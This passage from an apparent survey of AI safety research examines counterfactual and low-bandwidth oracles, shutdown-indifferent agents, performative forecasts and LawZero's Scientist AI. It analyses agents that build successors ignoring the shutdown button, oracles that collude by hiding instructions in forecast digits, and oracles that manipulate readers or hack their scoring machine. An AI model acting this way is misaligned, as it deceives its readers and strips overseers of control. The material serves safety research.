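One advantage of this is that nobody can bribe or threaten the agent with something that happens only when E fails. But anyone who can offer it a benefit when E occurs can get it to do what they want in all the other worlds, and a very small benefit can be enough.

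### A wager with a businessperson

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, described how such an agent could lose everything it owns in a voluntary trade. The agent has Armstrong's compensated utility and the unreliable shutdown wire from the previous section, which here fails with probability 1 in 10^100. After the shutdown button is pressed, the agent therefore acts as if the wire will fail.

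The agent proposes a deal to a businessperson ten times as rich as itself. The agent will make sure that its own button is pressed. If the signal gets through, the agent will hand over all its assets. If the wire fails, the businessperson will hand over all of theirs.

Suppose the agent has £1 million and the businessperson has £10 million. The businessperson, who uses ordinary probabilities, expects to gain almost exactly £1 million. The agent values the deal as if it were sure to gain £10 million. When the signal gets through, the agent loses its £1 million, although its compensation includes the value of the businessperson's money.

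Both sides know the true probability, but they can agree on a deal because they weight the two outcomes differently. The terms depend on what the businessperson can afford. If the event had a probability of 1% instead, £1 million if it doesn't occur would have the same expected value to the businessperson as £99 million if it does. An agent that bargained hard could get the full £99 million. Its average wealth would stay the same, but it would have a 99% chance of ending up with nothing. With Fallenstein's wire, a fair price would be about £10^106, which nobody can pay, so the agent settles for far less.

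### What one answer can trade away

An oracle that can give only one answer has much less opportunity to make such deals. It has no money to stake. It would also need a partner who pays when an erasure occurs, but in that case nobody has read the answer, so nobody knows about the deal. Putting an offer in the answer would also usually make it a worse forecast, which would lower the oracle's score in the only worlds where it is rewarded.

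The oracle will still put a tiny gain in accuracy ahead of any harm to its readers. Suppose its true expectation is 6.01, and publishing 6.01 would start a panic but publishing 6.00 would not. Under squared error, rounding down would lower its score by 0.0001 points if an erasure occurred, or by an expected 0.000001 points if 1% of answers are erased. The oracle therefore answers 6.01. The harm is limited to what an honest forecast can cause, which can still be a lot.

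The oracle can choose among more equally rewarded answers if its answers are long or the scoring is coarse. If the scorer rounds forecasts to the nearest pound, the pence don't affect the reward, so the oracle has no reason to prefer harmless pence to harmful ones. Millions of versions of a long report may receive the same score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that their design places no limit on how much a counterfactual oracle can write. This is true of its incentives, but each extra page adds choices that the reward may not determine.

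Their paper also describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which has to choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read its answer every time, so the oracle can still make a forecast come true by announcing it, but it can't write its own message.

### Successors that ignore the shutdown button

An agent that builds things can give up far more than an oracle can. Soares and colleagues consider an agent with compensated utility that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. Their Theorem 6 shows that the agent will not give up anything to do this, even a moment of extra computing time.

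Before anyone presses the button, the agent maximises its normal utility given that nobody presses it. The theorem compares two actions. The first is better by ε if nobody presses the button, and the second is better by δ, according to the shutdown utility, if somebody does. The agent chooses the first action no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

Here is an example in which the stopping function costs 0.01 and leaving it out would be disastrous after a press.

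| Software | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility after a press | Compensation after a press | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Machines keep running | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

The compensation rises to offset the entire loss from the disaster, so the agent prefers machines that keep running even in worlds where somebody presses the button. A plain indicator reward for "no press" would lead to the same choice if the software didn't affect the chance of a press, because that reward ignores the shutdown utility.

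Soares and colleagues thought this would be harder to fix than the agent's habit of managing the news, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, although it still leads the agent to take bad gambles such as Fallenstein's wager. They also see a conflict between two of their requirements. The agent is supposed to keep its successors able to shut down, and otherwise to behave exactly like an agent with the normal utility function. But an agent with that utility function wouldn't put any resources into a stopping function. Designers also can't simply tell the agent to preserve shutdown above all else, since it might then use enormous resources checking repeatedly that it could still shut down.

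### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's 2025 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposed ranking five objectives instead of balancing two. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of them. It receives no compensation for a safety violation, so it still counts a disaster after a shutdown command as a disaster.

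The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a violation. For example, truthfulness scores +1 if everything the agent tells people is true and −1 otherwise. If its weight is α₃, a lie costs 2α₃. Avoiding irreversible effects has a weight of α₄ and a score between −1 and 0, so a lie could gain at most α₄ there. The task has a weight of α₅ and a score between −B and B, so a lie could gain at most 2Bα₅ there. Telling the truth is therefore always better if

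2α₃ > α₄ + 2Bα₅.

With B = 10, α₅ = 1 and α₄ = 41, the agent could gain at most 61 points by lying. A weight of 42 on truthfulness is enough, because the agent would then lose 84 points for the lie.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a one-round game in which the agent can act immediately, switch itself off or wait for a person's permission. It proves that every optimal policy waits, because the highest-ranked objective rewards waiting and the weights prevent the other objectives from outweighing it.

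The design also addresses the worry about endless checking. The second objective penalises any change, relative to doing nothing, in how well the switch is expected to work, so the agent gains nothing by making the switch ever more secure.

A later theorem, about games with many rounds, covers successors. In it, Nayebi defines creating a new agent so that the new agent always inherits the same five objectives. This removes the choice that the construction agent faced, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent with that choice would make it well. If an attacker could rewrite the agent's objectives, no general procedure could determine for every agent whether it would ever violate the safety requirements. An efficient randomised procedure can, however, check for violations over a limited number of steps.

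The theorem allows for errors in learning the objectives and in planning, and bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But it applies only if the agent cares very little about later rounds. The discount factor γ is how much the agent values a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires a safety margin that is smaller than α₄ to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that is larger than 4α₄, which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, it is 11,111 times as large for five rounds as for one. Nayebi describes the results as a guide to what developers should measure, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

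### Several oracles and one question

An oracle's indifference to unerased worlds protects its readers only if no other oracle's answers affect the worlds in which it is scored. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two answers. People want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle reports E(F | E₁), because its score depends only on E₁.

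The fictional company from their simulation shows the difference. Its profit is 6 if nobody sees a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if people see the forecast o. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of erasure. If the first answer is erased, the second oracle forecasts 6, and people usually read that, which raises the profit to 7.8. The first oracle anticipates this and reports

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782.

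The rule against asking again prevents this within one organisation, but other organisations may have oracles of their own. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* said that if each organisation erased answers at separate random times, the oracles might learn from each other's published forecasts. The commenter's example was separate groups building oracles to predict the stock market.

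We can work this out for the same company. Suppose two banks each have an oracle, each answer has a separate 1% chance of erasure, and the profit depends on the average of the published forecasts. When one bank erases its answer, people can still read the other bank's answer 99% of the time. If both oracles forecast o, the average profit in the episodes that train them is

0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6.

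Both oracles keep adjusting until this equals o, at about 10.4. That is almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, although each oracle learned only from episodes in which its own answer was hidden. The result is worse in the bank run example. If two newspapers with such oracles both started with a forecast of 70%, their forecasts would drift up to about 88%, even though the chance of a run would be 10% if neither published anything.

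The remedy is joint erasure, in which a single random draw hides every oracle's answer to the question. The training episodes then contain no published forecasts, and both banks' oracles learn to forecast 6. Another option is to keep separate draws and score an answer only when both answers are erased. This also gives the right forecast, but with two oracles and 1% erasures it scores only one episode in 10,000, compared with one in 100 under joint erasure.

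Forecasts about the distant future need a longer silence after an erasure. If a forecast covers 90 days, an oracle that people consult on day 30 can still affect the result. A participant in Armstrong's contest accepted that people should stop using such oracles for as long as the forecasts run. An oracle that answers one question a week, with a 1% chance of erasure each time, would have an erasure about every two years, followed by three months of silence. The participants discussed buying insurance against the lost income. It may also be difficult to have competing companies and governments all observe the same silence, as they would need to.

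### Deals between oracles

Armstrong later acknowledged that oracles with separate erasures might also cooperate. Each could use its answer to tell people how to build an AI system that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. Suppose this reward is 100, an honest answer scores 36 when erased, and each answer has a 1% chance of erasure. If both oracles answer honestly, each expects a reward of 0.36. If both include the instructions, each expects about 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99, because when one answer is erased, people still read the other 99% of the time. The oracles could put the instructions in the last digits of a forecast, which would barely reduce its accuracy.

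The instructions an oracle puts in its answer help only the other oracle. An oracle that considers only the effects of its answer does slightly better by leaving them out, whatever the other oracle does. But an oracle that reasons like the people who take one box in Newcomb's problem might treat its choice as evidence of what a similar oracle will do, and include the instructions. Armstrong thought the result would depend on the oracles' decision theories, their incentives and the precautions people take.

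Joint erasure blocks this deal as well, because nobody reads the other oracle's instructions in the episodes that count. This works only if each oracle believes that joint erasure covers all the others. If it suspects that another oracle somewhere has a separate draw, it may still try to cooperate with that oracle. One commenter proposed that each oracle instead forecast as if every process that reasons as it does had produced a blank answer, but admitted that defining which processes count might be hard.

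Low-bandwidth oracles can cooperate more directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers and designers who trust only messages of up to five bits, enough to choose among 32 options. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the halves could form a dangerous message that gets both oracles released.

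### Later episodes and the scoring machine

A single oracle that cares about later episodes could do the same thing by spreading a message over several answers. Such an oracle is no longer indifferent to its readers.

Even a slight interest in later episodes matters when erasures are rare. Suppose a misleading answer would lower the oracle's score by 1 if erased. If people read it, it would bring the oracle L points in later episodes, which count for w times as much as points in the present one. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle gives the misleading answer when

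0.99 × w × L > 0.01 × 1.

If the oracle counts later rewards at one hundredth of their value, a gain of just over 1 point is enough. Making erasures ten times rarer would reduce the necessary gain to about a tenth of a point.

A similar problem arises because a machine records the zero that the oracle receives when people read its answer. If an answer could persuade a reader to change that record to 100, and the oracle cared about the changed record, the oracle would expect 0.99 × 100 = 99 from that answer, compared with 0.36 from an honest one.

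The oracle's answers can be corrupted even if it doesn't attack the machine itself. Dai's post points out that the oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI system will take control of its rewards before the true value arrives. Suppose an honest answer would score 36, and the oracle expects the hostile party to give 37 for an answer that suits that party. The oracle then gives the second answer, which people read 99% of the time, even though the hostile party gives the extra point only in the erased worlds.

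Dai therefore objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke calling their designs "both safe and useful". Their paper does limit this claim to cases where the tasks remain episodic, nobody can manipulate the scoring, and people take precautions when they use several oracles.

An oracle that cares only about the present episode might still have a reason to influence its readers. Another commenter on Dai's post imagined one that persuades people to run many copies of it in conditions that almost guarantee a perfect score. If the oracle can't tell which copy it is, the existence of these copies makes it more likely that its present episode is taking place in those conditions.

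### What training may produce

These arguments concern an agent that maximises the reward as the designers wrote it, but a trained system may pursue something else. Paul Christiano emphasised this during Armstrong's contest, while discussing a proposal by Evan Hubinger. Under the proposal, if an erasure occurred, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle's score would depend on how closely its own answer matched the person's. Dai asked whether the oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the person easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle that cared only about its score on each question would have no reason to do so.

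But Christiano distrusted this whole style of argument, including his own reply. The inference from "manipulation doesn't increase the reward" to "the system won't manipulate" assumes that the system is trying to get the reward. He preferred to ask which systems a given training method would select. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* records that Armstrong gave Christiano $50 for this critique and credited it with improving his own understanding of both their approaches.

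In the comments on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised the same issue about the physical machine that computes the score. He objected that making it hard to hack would still leave people "running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Dai suggested keeping the answer in a protected memory and using a very simple calculation to compare it with the true value. Another participant replied that gradient descent wouldn't train a system to hack the scorer, and that the real question was what goals the trained system would have.

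Dai then distinguished two systems that training might produce. One tries to make its answer close to the true value, and the other tries to make the machine record a good score. They behave identically in every episode without hacking, so the designers can't tell from those scores which one they have. Even the first system might try to change the true value to match its answer. Dai concluded that designers need a system that acts as if it had no influence on the true value, even if it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

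In the dispute mentioned earlier over whether training would produce a system that cares about later episodes, one participant argued that a system trained to value future steps within an episode might continue to do so after the episode ends, especially if the boundary between episodes is unclear. Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle can have episodes of a single step, which leave no future steps to value. Gradient descent should also reduce any concern for later episodes that makes the present score worse. This argument doesn't apply to a system that cares about later episodes but finds no opportunity to benefit from them during training, because it would get the same scores as one that doesn't care.

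*Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that when an oracle learns from historical data, several policies can fit the data equally well. One policy might forecast what will actually happen, including the effects of its own forecast, while another might forecast what would happen in some other situation, such as one where nobody reads the forecast. Both policies would fit the data perfectly if no oracle's forecasts influenced the events in it.

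Random erasures can help distinguish these two policies. For the fictional company, an oracle that accounted for its own influence would forecast about 10.4 if people read 99% of its answers, with a squared error of about 19 in every erased episode. An oracle that forecast 6 would have no error in those episodes, so training on them would favour it.

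## Whether the conditional answer is the one people need

An oracle's forecast of a profit of 6 for the fictional company is correct if nobody reads it, but the profit is 7.8 if people do. The forecast is E(F | E), the expected value of F given erasure, and E is false whenever someone reads the forecast. How much this matters depends on why people asked for it.

### When an erased answer is still useful

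Conditioning on E often makes no difference. Tomorrow's rainfall, for example, doesn't depend on whether anyone reads a forecast, so if erasures are random, E(F | E) is also the expected rainfall after people have read the answer.

A weaker condition is enough if the reader only wants the best option from a list. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose two shares would rise by 8% and 5% if the oracle said nothing, and naming a share as the better one adds 2 percentage points to its rise. Naming the first share takes its rise to 10%. Naming the second takes its rise to 7%, which is still less than the first share's 8%. The first share is therefore the right answer whether or not people read it, although aSpecific forecast of 8% would be wrong if they did. If naming a share added 4 points, whichever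 share the oracle named would rise more.

People ask for warnings so that they can prevent what the warnings predict. Suppose a disease outbreak has an 80% chance of happening if nobody sees a forecast. Publishing a forecast of p changes the chance to 0.8 − 0.75p, because higher forecasts lead more people to get vaccinated. The counterfactual oracle reports 80%, people read it, and the chance falls to 20%. The forecast was wrong once people had read it, but they learned from it how likely an outbreak would be without a warning, which is what they needed to know.

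The difficulty arises when readers want to know what will happen now that everyone has the answer. Such questions are performative, meaning that the true answer depends on the answer given. For example, an investor deciding whether to buy shares in the fictional company wants the answer 7.8, not 6.

One investor could see from past published forecasts that profits always turn out 30% higher, and privately correct the forecast by multiplying 6 by 1.3. But if the investor published the corrected figure and the market treated it as the new forecast, the profit would rise again and the correction would be wrong too.

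### Forecasts that come true once published

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Three scholars replied in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog.

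In modern notation, an answer p to the question "how likely is B?" is self-consistent if

P(B | answer = p) = p.

In words, the probability of B after people hear the forecast p is p. A forecast of a quantity such as profit has to equal the expected profit after people hear the forecast.

The 1954 argument shows that such an answer exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, the outcomes form an unbroken curve from the left side to the right. The curve must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome.

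For the fictional company, the self-consistent forecast is 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure from earlier. For every company in that simulation, the self-consistent forecast is 1.75 times the profit the company would make if nobody saw a forecast. An investor can rely on the 10.5, but only because the forecast has added 4.5 to the profit.

Self-consistency can make a warning less effective. In the outbreak example, the self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.8 − 0.75p, so both the forecast and the resulting chance of an outbreak are about 46%. A forecast of 80% would have been false, but it would have reduced the chance to 20%.

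There may also be several self-consistent answers. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Someone who always published 90% would see runs 90% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such forecasts to echo chambers, because the data people collect after publishing one never contradict it. The data also don't show that a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate and would have saved most of the banks.

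Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that learning algorithms can always find forecasts that match outcomes in this sense, often with no more data than ordinary forecasting needs. But Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can pass every statistical test of whether they match outcomes and still explain none of the variation in what happens, which is the worst possible result by that measure. In a milder version of this problem, all three bank run forecasts are exactly right about the probability, but the forecast of 60% has a much larger expected error than the other two.

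Perdomo's result doesn't need continuity, because the forecaster may choose at random between forecasts. Suppose a government releases its fuel reserves if the published chance of a shortage is 50% or more. Releasing them makes the chance 10%, and without the release it is 70%, so no single forecast matches the chance that results from publishing it. A forecaster who says 49% about two-thirds of the time and 50% otherwise will be right on average, since shortages will happen about 49% of the time. But shortages will follow 70% of the 49% forecasts and 10% of the 50% forecasts, so the forecasts are accurate only by tests too coarse to distinguish 49% from 50%.

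Researchers disagree about how often real reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that for markets under uncertainty, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

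### A range instead of a number

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because, if the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, an answer that assumes no readers describes the wrong world. The objection is strong for the investor but weak for people who want a warning, since they need to know what would happen without one.

People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so Heitzig doesn't want to stop those answers from influencing them. Heitzig worries that the oracle may have several self-consistent answers to choose from. A capable system could learn to choose the one that led to outcomes it favoured.

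In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. With no answer, the chance of success is 40%. The following table gives the chance after some possible answers, calculated from Heitzig's formula.

| Published answer | 0% | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
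|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 31% | 54% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

A counterfactual oracle would answer 40%, but giving that answer would make the chance 31%. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% are self-consistent. The 80% answer is unstable, because giving a slightly lower figure would make the chance lower still, and repeated corrections would bring the forecast down to 10%. If an oracle had to give one self-consistent number, its choice would determine whether the company was likely to fail or succeed, and the founder's question provides no basis for that choice.

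Heitzig therefore lets the oracle report a set of probabilities, C. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle reports C. Requiring only that f(C) lies in C is too weak. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass, so the oracle can still choose between them. The whole range from 0% to 100% also passes, but it gives the founder no information.

The stronger requirement is

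C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The right-hand side collects the results of reporting every subset C′ of C, including C itself and the empty set, which stands for refusing to answer. If the founder hears "10% to 40%" and acts as if the oracle had said "10% to 20%", the result must still lie between 10% and 40%. Every value in C must also be one that some reading of C would bring about.

Many sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them is contained in all the others. Enlarging C can only add results to the right-hand side, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operation has a smallest solution, called its least fixed point. The oracle reports this set, which we can build up from the empty set.

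1. Refusing to answer leads to a 40% chance, so 40% must be in the set.
2. Reporting 40% leads to 31%, so 31% must be in it too.
3. Reporting 31% alone leads to 23%, and reporting both 31% and 40% leads to 27%, so we add those.

In Heitzig's example, this process ends with every value from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. The gaps appear because his founder finds ambiguous answers unsettling, which pulls the chance of success back toward 40%.

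The result is simpler if we allow only intervals and assume that the outcome rises continuously with the forecast, or at least never falls, and that reporting a range never leads to an outcome outside those that the single figures in it would produce. The smallest interval then runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-consistent value that repeated corrections would reach. A founder who reacted only to the middle of a range would hear "10% to 40%", and her chance of success would be about 18%. The fictional company's investors would hear "6 to 10.5", and if they also reacted to the middle, the profit would be 9.15.

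Neither answer is false once people have read it. But the founder isn't told about 80% or 90%, because corrections that start at 40% never reach those figures. Heitzig also offers a rule that reports the smallest solution containing the starting value and every self-consistent figure. This gives 10% to 90%, which treats the possible futures evenly but doesn't much help someone deciding whether to give up a job. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. The designers choose the rule in advance, so the oracle makes no choice itself.

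Giving a range can make a warning less effective. In the outbreak example, the risk falls as the forecast rises, so the simple interval result doesn't apply. The same construction still gives "20% to 80%". If people reacted to the middle of that range, the chance of an outbreak would be 42.5%, about twice what it would be if they were told 80%.

The largest assumption is that the oracle already knows f. The smallest solution exists without any further assumption, but f has to give a result for every set the oracle might report. Even if answers are limited to intervals with whole-percentage endpoints, there are 5,151 of them. We observe the result only for the interval the oracle reports, and Heitzig lists how to estimate the rest as an open question.

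### Asking about answers the system may not give

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a predictor meant to have no goals, as part of a system called Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a predictor that can influence the outcome it predicts with the example of a Brazil footballer who has to predict the result of a World Cup match. The footballer could make an accurate prediction by saying that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

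Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose a training method that gives the system no information about whether the effects of its predictions were good or bad. They call this consequence invariance. It excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and less obvious forms of selection, such as releasing several versions of the bank run forecaster and keeping the one with the smallest errors. That selection would favor the version that announced a run was certain over the honest one.

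A good predictor still has to account for the effects of its forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore train it on questions about a hypothetical answer q: if you were to output q, how likely would the event be? The founder's table is a list of replies to such questions. The person asking sets q, so the predictor can't improve its accuracy on the question by choosing a different q.

Bengio and colleagues make this more precise. They treat a published answer as an intervention, in the sense described earlier, and not as evidence. Otherwise, an oracle that usually says 90% about strong companies could take its own answer of 90% as a sign that this company was strong. For a question about y in a context x, a published answer q should satisfy

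q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. This is the 1954 condition in causal form, and it may have several solutions or none.

Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses between the solutions by written criteria that people can inspect, so the predictor doesn't make the choice. If there is no solution, the scaffold can publish an answer that comes close to satisfying the equation. In the fuel example, it would say just under 50%, which is off by about 20 points because the true chance is then 70%. Saying exactly 50% would be off by 40 points.

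If there are several solutions, one permitted criterion is the lowest predicted risk of harm. This would select 10% for the bank, and 90% for the founder if the designers counted a company's failure as a harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the answer that commits to the least about the future. Heitzig offers the least fixed point as an exact version of such a rule. The harm criterion does steer the world, but openly and toward a goal that the designers have written down. Whether this is a defect depends on how much people trust the designers.

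The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which estimates how much publishing an answer would raise the risk of harm compared with publishing nothing. LawZero describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the system declines to answer. This comparison treats silence as safe, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. The outbreak is one of those cases, because silence leaves the chance at 80%.

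### What the safety theorem assumes

Removing rewards for consequences doesn't prove that a trained predictor will be harmless. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous one. The designers first name a harmful event. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

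The theorem then sorts all possible predictors into bands, according to how far they are from the ideal predictor on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network is random. Let C be the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a band. At every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

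C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

The argument depends on whether R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one mistaken belief about psychology could produce all the errors, and the share could then be close to 1%.

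For C, they argue that there is no reason to expect training to favour dangerous predictors, because nothing in it rewards harmful consequences. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training does reward, such as consistency. They concede that nobody can directly compute R or C. Tests could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but couldn't prove that it is small.

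The full safety argument also requires the ideal predictor itself to be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, even though many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful. The training data must contain enough information to recognise the hazards, and nobody may have selected the data to steer the result. The theorem covers one predictor at a time, so it doesn't address several oracles reading each other's forecasts.

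Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, and one of their examples shows a gap in the definition. In the example, a number moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes any probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that probability becomes the true one. The predictor could therefore push the number toward a target by forecasting 75% when the number is to the left of the target and 25% when it is to the right, and every forecast would be correct. The definition requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike if they are equally likely in advance. This excludes steering toward +5, because the predictor would have to steer just as strongly toward −5. But zero is its own mirror image, so the definition allows steering toward zero.

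Critics of the programme argue that a predictor without goals can still give dangerous advice. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the most accurate answer might describe a plan that involves building a powerful AI agent. The guardrail would help only if the designers had named the resulting harm and the predictor foresaw it. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees don't cover misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

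Critics also doubt that a system can learn what causes what from a fixed collection of data, since the same correlations can fit several causal explanations. Agents that run their own experiments can distinguish between these explanations, so a laboratory that refuses to build such agents may fall behind. One reply is that the data already describe many human experiments, that causes come before effects, and that people's ordinary causal language is usually right. This information helps more with questions about medicine or physics than with questions about the effects of the system's own answers, because no past experiment involved people reading those answers. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes, and adding the results to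 the training data.

### What each method can check

The fictional company shows how the three approaches differ.

| | What the reader learns | What remains to be chosen | What events can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasure | The profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast | Nothing, if one answer scores best | The answer itself, whenever an erasure occurs |
| Hypothetical answers | A forecast of 6 leads to 7.8, and a forecast of 10.5 leads to 10.5 | Which forecast to publish, if several are self-consistent | Only the estimate for the forecast that people read |
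| Set-valued answer | The profit will be between 6 and 10.5 | The rule for selecting the set, which designers fix in advance | Whether the profit falls in the published range |

Hypothetical answers are the most informative. Someone who has the full list of them can work out the erased answer, by looking at the case where the answer is blank, and can also find every self-consistent answer. But if the system showed everyone the full list, the list would itself be a published answer, and none of its entries would describe the effects of publishing it.

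Erasure is the easiest method to check, because each erased episode yields the true value of what the oracle was asked to forecast. Episodes in which people read the answer yield only a little information about the other two methods. For example, a profit of 6 after a blank and 7.8 after a forecast of 6 doesn't show what the profit would be after a forecast of 10.5. The evidence is even weaker for probabilities, because the founder's company will succeed or fail only once, and either result is compatible with "10% to 40%".

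An operator can find out what other answers would lead to only by publishing them. It could occasionally replace the system's answer with a random figure and record what happened, much as random erasure replaces it with a blank. Some founders would be told 90% when the best estimate was 31%. If readers learned of the practice, they might trust the figures less, and the operator would be measuring reactions to a less trusted forecast.
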